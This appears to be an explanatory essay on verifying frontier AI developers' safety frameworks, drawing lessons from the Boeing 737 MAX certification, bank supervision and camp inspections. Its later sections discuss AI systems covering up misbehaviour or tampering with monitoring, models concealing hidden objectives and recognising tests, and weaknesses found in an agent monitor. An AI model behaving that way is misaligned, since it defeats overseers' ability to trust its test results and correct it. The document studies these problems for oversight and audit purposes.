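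The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017 without fully understanding MCAS, part of its flight-control software. At a May 2012 meeting, Boeing showed officials 482 slides, in which only two lines of text mentioned MCAS, according to Insurance Journal. Boeing later changed the system, and FAA staff involved in flight testing knew about the changes, but the engineers responsible for certification did not, Courthouse News reported. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA did not completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. It also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, so the process had allowed the misunderstanding.

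*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure after an 18-month investigation, describes how Boeing influenced what officials saw. In 2013 Boeing planned to describe MCAS as part of an existing function, which would avoid closer certification and extra pilot training. A Boeing employee who was supposed to represent the FAA agreed. In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing did not tell the FAA about this test, and no rule required it to.

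The problem continued after the crashes. When the FAA was deciding whether the aircraft could fly again, it tested pilots' reaction times in a simulator. The Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing inappropriately influenced those tests.

The people acting for the FAA were Boeing employees, which made it hard for them to be independent. In 2016, one raised concerns inside the company about repeated MCAS activation and faulty sensor data, but the concerns did not reach the FAA. In an internal Boeing survey that November, 39% of these employees said they had experienced "undue pressure". Some FAA managers also sided with Boeing against their own experts, for example over protecting the 787 from lightning.

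Boeing was under pressure to catch up with Airbus, which was selling a new fuel-efficient aircraft, the A320neo. The House committee's staff found that Boeing had tried hard to cut costs and keep the 737 MAX on schedule. This competitive pressure resembles the race between AI developers more than anything in the camp industry does.

The 737 MAX case shows how an expert firm's failure can differ from a small firm's. An official could find the gaps in Camp Mystic's plan by reading it, but could not have learned from Boeing's two lines about MCAS how pilots would cope with the system. The FAA needed the simulator result or a test of its own. The inspector general noted that the FAA had historically kept an excellent safety record, so the case does not show that delegation usually fails.

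### When it pays to follow the plan

A simple calculation shows how penalties affect large and small firms. Suppose a firm cares only about money. It follows its plan when

*C* < *p* × *F* + *A*

where *C* is the cost of following the plan, *p* is the chance that the regulator detects and punishes a breach, *F* is the penalty, and *A* is the accident losses that the firm itself would expect to avoid. Ignore *A* at first.

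A developer with yearly revenue of $47 billion, the rate Anthropic stated in May 2026, takes in about $1.8 billion every two weeks. If its safety framework requires it to delay a release by two weeks, and the delay loses it 1% of that period's revenue (an invented figure), the delay costs about $18 million. The invented camp in the last row has to buy a $30,000 warning system and would lose a $3 million season if the state caught it without one.

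| | Cost of following the plan | Penalty | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Developer facing California's maximum for one violation** | $18 million | $1 million | Even 100% is not enough |
| **Developer facing a fine of 3% of turnover** | $18 million | $1.4 billion | About 1.3% |
| **Camp facing the loss of its season** | $30,000 | $3 million | 1% |

The developer earns more than 15,000 times as much as the camp, but if the penalty grows with revenue, almost the same chance of detection is enough to deter it. Deterrence depends on the size of the sanction relative to the cost of complying. Under California's law, a court would have to find at least 19 violations and impose the maximum for each before the penalties exceeded the cost of the delay. If the chance of detection were 10%, it would take about 181 violations.

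The result depends heavily on the cost of the delay. If it cost 10% of the fortnight's revenue, the 3% fine would work only if the chance of detection were above about 13%. If it cost the whole fortnight's revenue, the fine would be too small even if detection were certain. The EU also bases its maximum on turnover in the previous financial year, which favours fast-growing companies. If that year's turnover was only $10 billion, the chance of detection needed for the $18 million delay would rise to 6%. Small operators face expensive choices too. If the camp had to spend $600,000 moving its cabins, the expense would be justified only if it otherwise faced at least a 20% chance of losing its season.

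A severe penalty also deters few people if nobody expects to receive it. Texas could already refuse a camp's licence before the 2025 flood, but its inspector had recorded that Camp Mystic's plan met the requirements, so the chance of detection was close to zero.

Boeing's earlier dealings with the FAA show how small a penalty can be compared with a large firm's profits. In 2015 Boeing paid $12 million to settle several enforcement cases. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure compared this with more than $80 billion in gross profit over the five years when most of the violations occurred, which makes the payment about 0.015% of the profit. Boeing could have owed another $24 million if it broke the agreement. By June 2019 it had reportedly missed some obligations, and the FAA had not sought the money.

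Adding *A* can change the answer. Suppose the two-week delay lowers the chance of an accident that would cost the developer $10 billion by 0.2 percentage points. The expected saving is $20 million, so the delay pays for itself even without a regulator. BP's costs from the Deepwater Horizon disaster show that such losses can be far larger than most fines.

But a possible loss motivates a firm only if it believes the accident could happen. Boeing had a strong financial interest in avoiding two crashes and a grounding that had lasted 18 months by the time of the House report. It had assumed that pilots would handle an MCAS failure, so it probably saw little to gain from a safer design. A developer that wants to release a model can make the same mistake in estimating the 0.2 percentage points. *A* also leaves out losses to other people that the firm will never have to pay for.

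### What pulls the other way

Fines are a small part of what a frontier developer could lose. Business customers may leave if its agents break into other people's computers, and investors may doubt the company if it cannot control its products. Avoiding a $1 million penalty would not have justified the 2026 pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic, so the companies must have had other reasons, such as preventing another incident or protecting their reputations. But investors can also push a company to move faster, especially if they fear a rival will take the market.

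Staff may be able to restrain a developer more than they could a camp. AI researchers have rare skills and can usually find another job, whereas a camp counsellor is often a student working for the summer. Employees protected by SB 53 can also sue a developer that retaliates against them for reporting dangers, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). But relying on staff has limits. The Boeing employee who raised concerns about MCAS told his colleagues, and the warning went no further. Many whistleblowers did contact the House committee, but its investigation began only after the second crash.

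A company with money also has more to lose from civil liability. The families of Camp Mystic's victims face a bankrupt business, whereas a frontier developer could pay a very large judgment. But SB 53 does not let private citizens sue a developer for violating it, so injured people would have to rely on other laws. They would also have to prove that the developer caused their losses, which could be hard if a criminal had used its model along with many other tools.

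Frontier developers should be easier to watch than hundreds of summer camps because there are so few of them. A regulator with 50 specialists could assign five to each of ten developers and let them learn how that developer works.

One risk of close oversight is that officials who deal with one company for years may come to see its deadlines as their own. The FAA had a 47-person office just for overseeing Boeing, which the inspector general still considered too small, according to World of Aviation. In a draft survey from 2020, 56% of staff in the FAA's aircraft certification service said there was too much outside influence on the agency and that it was affecting safety.

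Germany's supervisors also oversaw only 45 banks that used their own models, and they examined each model before approving it. Behn and colleagues found the underestimates in the central bank's own credit register, which recorded what different banks had reported about the same borrower. The authorities already had the data to check one bank's estimate against another's.

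## What would it take to verify a frontier developer's safety framework?

AI models have no equivalent of the German central bank's credit register, and often only the developer has tested an unreleased model. An outsider therefore needs evidence from inside the company to verify a safety framework. In an invented but typical example, a developer promises to test each new model for dangerous cyber capability before staff use it, and to restrict access if the model crosses a threshold.

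### Following one promise

| What the outsider needs to know | What the company can easily provide | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| **Did staff test the model before anyone used it?** | A dated test report | Access logs and computing records for every version of the model |
| **Did the test draw out the model's full ability?** | Scores and a description of the method | Repeating some of the tests with the safeguards off |
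| **Who decided what to do?** | A signed form | Messages and notes from that week, and private interviews |
| **Did the restriction hold?** | The access policy | Logs from the following months, and an attempt to get in without permission |

The first question is hard to answer because a developer rarely has just one model. It saves versions during training, adapts some for particular customers and may give internal tools wider permissions than the public product. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an auditor can correctly find the best-known product well controlled and miss a riskier system elsewhere in the company. The auditor therefore needs a full list of versions and the date staff first used each one. If the test report is dated 10 March and engineers were using the model on 2 March, the company broke its promise to test before use, whatever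 the score was.

A low score may only mean the testers did not try hard. Suppose a model breaks into a practice system on 5% of attempts. A tester who gives it one attempt will probably see it fail, but 50 independent attempts have about a 92% chance of producing at least one success. Testers also need a version without safeguards, because a refusal does not show what the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access but does not define it.

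An auditor can start with the framework to find out who made a decision. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a signatory's framework must describe who oversees risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance. The auditor can then compare that description with what people wrote at the time. When a monitoring tool flagged OpenAI's cybersecurity test in June 2026, on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. An auditor would want to know whether the framework gave them authority over that decision.

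The restriction takes longest to check, because someone may grant an exception months later to meet a deadline. The logs also have to be trustworthy. In October 2026 METR warned that AI systems could cover up their own misbehaviour, and urged companies to protect their monitoring tools as carefully as other critical security systems (METR's *Updates*).

### A threshold that METR checked

METR has already examined one real threshold, which concerned how much AI speeds up AI research. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. Anthropic was less certain in a private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it also thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's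 indicators.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold (METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). METR could tell how close a judgment this was, which the public could not have learned from Anthropic's wording, because it had the private report and its wider study drew on staff interviews and on internal data that Anthropic supplied over about 11 weeks (NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*).

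Even this access did not produce a clear answer. According to the blogger thezvi's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that wider study estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The speed of model improvement is not quite the same as how much AI contributes to the research. But if an estimate of the quantity in the framework were that uncertain, reasonable people could disagree about whether it had passed the threshold of two. A developer could avoid some of this disagreement by stating in advance how it will measure a threshold and what it will do if the range of estimates includes that threshold.

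### Four levels of audit

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for rating how much confidence an audit deserves. The table applies them to the cyber promise.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor could find out | What the auditor could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1, limited** | Weeks to a few months; remote use of several model versions and some internal documents | Whether standard tests reveal a dangerous capability | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
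| **AAL-2, moderate** | Months; partial access to the model's internal workings, test logs, decision records and staff | Whether the company ran its tests as described and followed its rule in the cases sampled | Problems in unsampled systems; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| **AAL-3, high** | Several years; full access to models, records and relevant staff | Whether the restriction held over time and across the company | Elaborate deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
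| **AAL-4, very high** | Continuous; tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Whether the restriction held even if the company was trying to cheat | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a minimum for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they thought the first level was already achievable and the second would be achievable by the middle of the year. They were much less certain about the top two levels, which they thought were possible in 2027 if serious investment began soon.

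AAL-1 is too limited to verify the cyber promise, because the auditor would run tests but rely largely on the company's statement that it had restricted the model. AAL-2 is the lowest level that could address all four questions, though only for a sample of models and decisions.

The scheme is still a proposal, and several of the people who wrote it work for organisations that carry out such assessments. Nobody has shown that an AAL-2 audit would catch the problems listed in the table. Companies could find out by planting known faults, such as a missing test or an unauthorised user, and counting how many the auditors found.

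Audits can also go out of date within days, because companies keep changing their models, filters and tools. Brundage and colleagues want each audit to state the conditions its conclusions depend on, and they want those conclusions to lapse when the conditions change.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. For the cyber promise, an embedded evaluator could watch the company respond to a test result instead of reconstructing the response months later. Anthropic first chose Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic said embedded evaluators could follow a model through training, see how the company made decisions and speak directly to employees (Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026)).

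A METR team had started work by 15 October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, except to customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings about risks, incidents or its practices. It can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to them. Other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

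Anthropic compares these evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect (Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*). Bank examiners work for a supervisor with legal powers, while METR is at Anthropic by invitation. Jacob Krell, a security consultant, objected that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents (Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). He is probably right about a full audit, but six people could follow a few promises from start to finish. If the company didn't know which ones they had chosen, its staff would have a reason to keep them all.

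One employee of METR and one of Redwood Research spent three weeks at OpenAI testing the system that monitors the company's agents, and they found several new weaknesses. METR published the work on 22 October. The two testers checked whether a safeguard worked, which cannot be determined by reading a framework, but they were there for only three weeks rather than permanently.

METR's November findings about Anthropic did not result from the September pledge either. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said this work began well before the pledge and was separate from it (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). It is too early to know what embedded evaluators will find, or what they will be able to publish when their findings are embarrassing.

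### Safety cases before training, and lists of changes

OpenAI also proposed in September that developers write safety cases before large training runs. The proposal would cover models that are never released to the public, such as the prototype that drove most of the Hugging Face attack, if their training runs were large enough.

Before training, though, the developer has no model to test and can only predict what the model will be able to do. A useful case would therefore include conditions that an outsider could check during training. For example, the developer might promise to test a saved version every two weeks, keep each version away from most staff until its test was complete, and stop training if the score passed a set limit.

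Leveson's objection to safety cases applies here too, since people who have already reserved the computers will look for reasons to go ahead. A reviewer with the power to delay the run would counter this, and would have more influence before the company spent the money. If the developer both writes and accepts the case, the only benefit is what its own staff gain from writing it.

An auditor also has to know which commitments were in force on the day of the test. Zhu's study found that companies often changed theirs without announcing it. An itemised list of changes would give the old and new wording, the date and the reason for each one. If a developer raised its cyber threshold a week before a model would have crossed the old one, readers would see it. This proposal would take the least work of any here, and anyone could check the list by comparing the old and new versions of the framework,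 though it would not show whether staff had tested anything.

### What tests of behaviour can prove

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that regulators are relying on tests for conclusions that tests cannot support, including that a model has no hidden objective, will not resist human control and lacks catastrophic capabilities. A model that conceals a hidden objective during a test produces the same record as a model that never had one.

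The argument holds only if concealment is perfect. Suppose 10% of models of a certain kind have a hidden objective, and models without one always pass the test. If models with a hidden objective always pass too, a pass is no evidence either way, and the chance of a hidden objective stays at 10%. If the test exposes half of them, a pass lowers the chance to about 5%. If it exposes only one in 20, the chance is still about 9.5%. Tests can therefore provide some evidence that a model has no hidden objective, but how much depends on the test's detection rate, which nobody can learn from ordinary results because the models it misses go unnoticed.

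Researchers can estimate that rate by training a hidden objective into a model and asking others to find it. Seth and Sankarapu describe a blind exercise of this kind, in which teams with tools for examining the model's internals did better than a team without access to the model's data.

The cyber promise is easier to verify than the absence of a hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests can show that a model has a capability. If a model breaks into a well-defended practice system, it has the ability to do so. A failed attempt is weaker evidence that it lacks the ability, so a cautious developer would restrict the model until it had good evidence that the model was below the threshold, instead of waiting for a test to show that it was above. The remaining questions, about dates, decisions and access, concern the company's conduct, and answering them doesn't require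 testing the model.

Seth and Sankarapu also overstate what some laws demand. Of their seven main examples, they rate California's SB 53 as having the worst mismatch between its safety claims and the access available to verifiers. But SB 53 requires a developer to describe its approach and follow it, not to prove that a model has no hidden objective. They acknowledge that a company can comply with a law even when the law's underlying claims remain hard to check, and that their ratings involve judgment.

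Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Seth and Sankarapu cite research in which models from several developers distinguished test settings from real use. A good test result may then not show how a model normally behaves, just as an announced inspection may not show how a factory normally runs. Testers can make their tests resemble ordinary work and compare the results with records of real use, but both methods may miss behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances.

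Seth and Sankarapu propose looking inside the model as well. Probes are simple statistical tools that read a model's internal activity. In one study, they caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. If one response in 1,000 were deceptive, more than 90% of the alarms would still be false, so probes are better for choosing what to investigate than for proving anything. Independent verifiers also seldom have the access they need to use probes. Seth and Sankarapu themselves consider these methods too immature to fill the gap alone.

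### Access, goodwill and who picks the auditor

Regulators have struggled to get access too. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that in May 2026 the European Commission had no hands-on access to the newest models. OpenAI had offered access to one, GPT-5.5 Cyber. The Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times about its Mythos model, but a spokesperson could not say whether access would follow. Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos. The Commission has been able to demand access since August, but it still needs staff who can use that access and a secure place for them to work.

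Private evaluators have no such power. In early 2026 METR assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. None of the companies had the right to approve the public report, which METR considered a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. But each could withdraw without outsiders knowing at any point before it approved the use of its private information. METR stood by its conclusions but acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its need for good relationships had affected its judgment. It challenged few redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

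METR does criticise the companies it depends on. It reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a survey about how people used the model had weaknesses. Anthropic later gave METR more access. The dependence is more likely to affect what evaluators leave out and which evaluators companies invite.

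Because the terms are voluntary, a company can also loosen or tighten them within days. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people saying that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over evaluators' publications on 5 October. Three days later, Anthropic's position had softened in talks with some evaluators. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

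Anthropic pays Accenture for its evaluations, though it has said that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Changing who pays would not remove all the pressure on evaluators. METR takes no fees and had raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August, but it still needs access from the laboratories. Its employee Rif Saurous told California senators about "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with them.

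If California took up the proposal to assign auditors itself, an auditor could no longer win work by being lenient. But the law would also have to guarantee the auditor's access to information, or the company could show them very little. The state would have few qualified people to choose from. Many experts own shares in AI companies, which is why Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit.

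### Cost, secrecy and security

Audit fees are a weak objection for the largest developers. Anthropic stated in May 2026 that its revenue was running at $47 billion a year, so a $5 million audit would cost it about an hour's revenue. Staff time and research delays would cost more than the fee, and the fee itself would be a burden for a much smaller developer.

Secrecy is a more serious problem. METR's main November report on Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), notes that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details could help other developers go faster and so make the risks worse. That is a reasonable argument for withholding the details from the public, but not from a regulator bound to secrecy, who could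 judge whether the redactions were fair. The November recommendations in California would give regulators unredacted findings.

Each additional person with access increases the risk of theft. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key to public models, although it believed that no sensitive information was lost. Companies can reduce the risk by making auditors work on company premises and devices, as METR's team at Anthropic does, and they already share secrets with financial auditors and security testers on similar terms. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have also tested a protected computing environment that keeps each side's material hidden from the other, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

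### Which checks carry over from small operators

Surprise inspections and random sampling would also work well at frontier AI developers. An auditor can pick a model and a week at random and ask to see the logs the same day. A second team can repeat a sample of the first team's tests. Private interviews are as useful in an AI laboratory as in a mine, since engineers know which steps people skip. Fixed rules work in AI as they do in other industries. A ban on using a model internally before a recorded test is nearly as easy to check as a ban on cabins in a floodplain.

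Drills carry over partly to frontier AI. An auditor could tell on-call staff one night that a model has crossed the cyber threshold, and time how long they take to restrict access. This would test the staff and their tools, but it wouldn't show whether the developer would restrict access with a valuable release at stake.

Desk review is much less useful, because a framework may be well written even when the testing behind it is weak. A general inspector with a checklist also can't judge whether testers drew out a model's full ability. An annual visit may be enough for a camp with permanent buildings, but a developer may change its models several times between visits.

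Inspecting the hazard itself is the hardest check to transfer to frontier AI. A cabin's height above the river doesn't change when an inspector arrives, but a model may behave differently during a test. To check this part of a framework, auditors need specialists, access to the model's internal workings, and records of its behavior in ordinary use. Even then, they may be unable to rule out a hidden danger.
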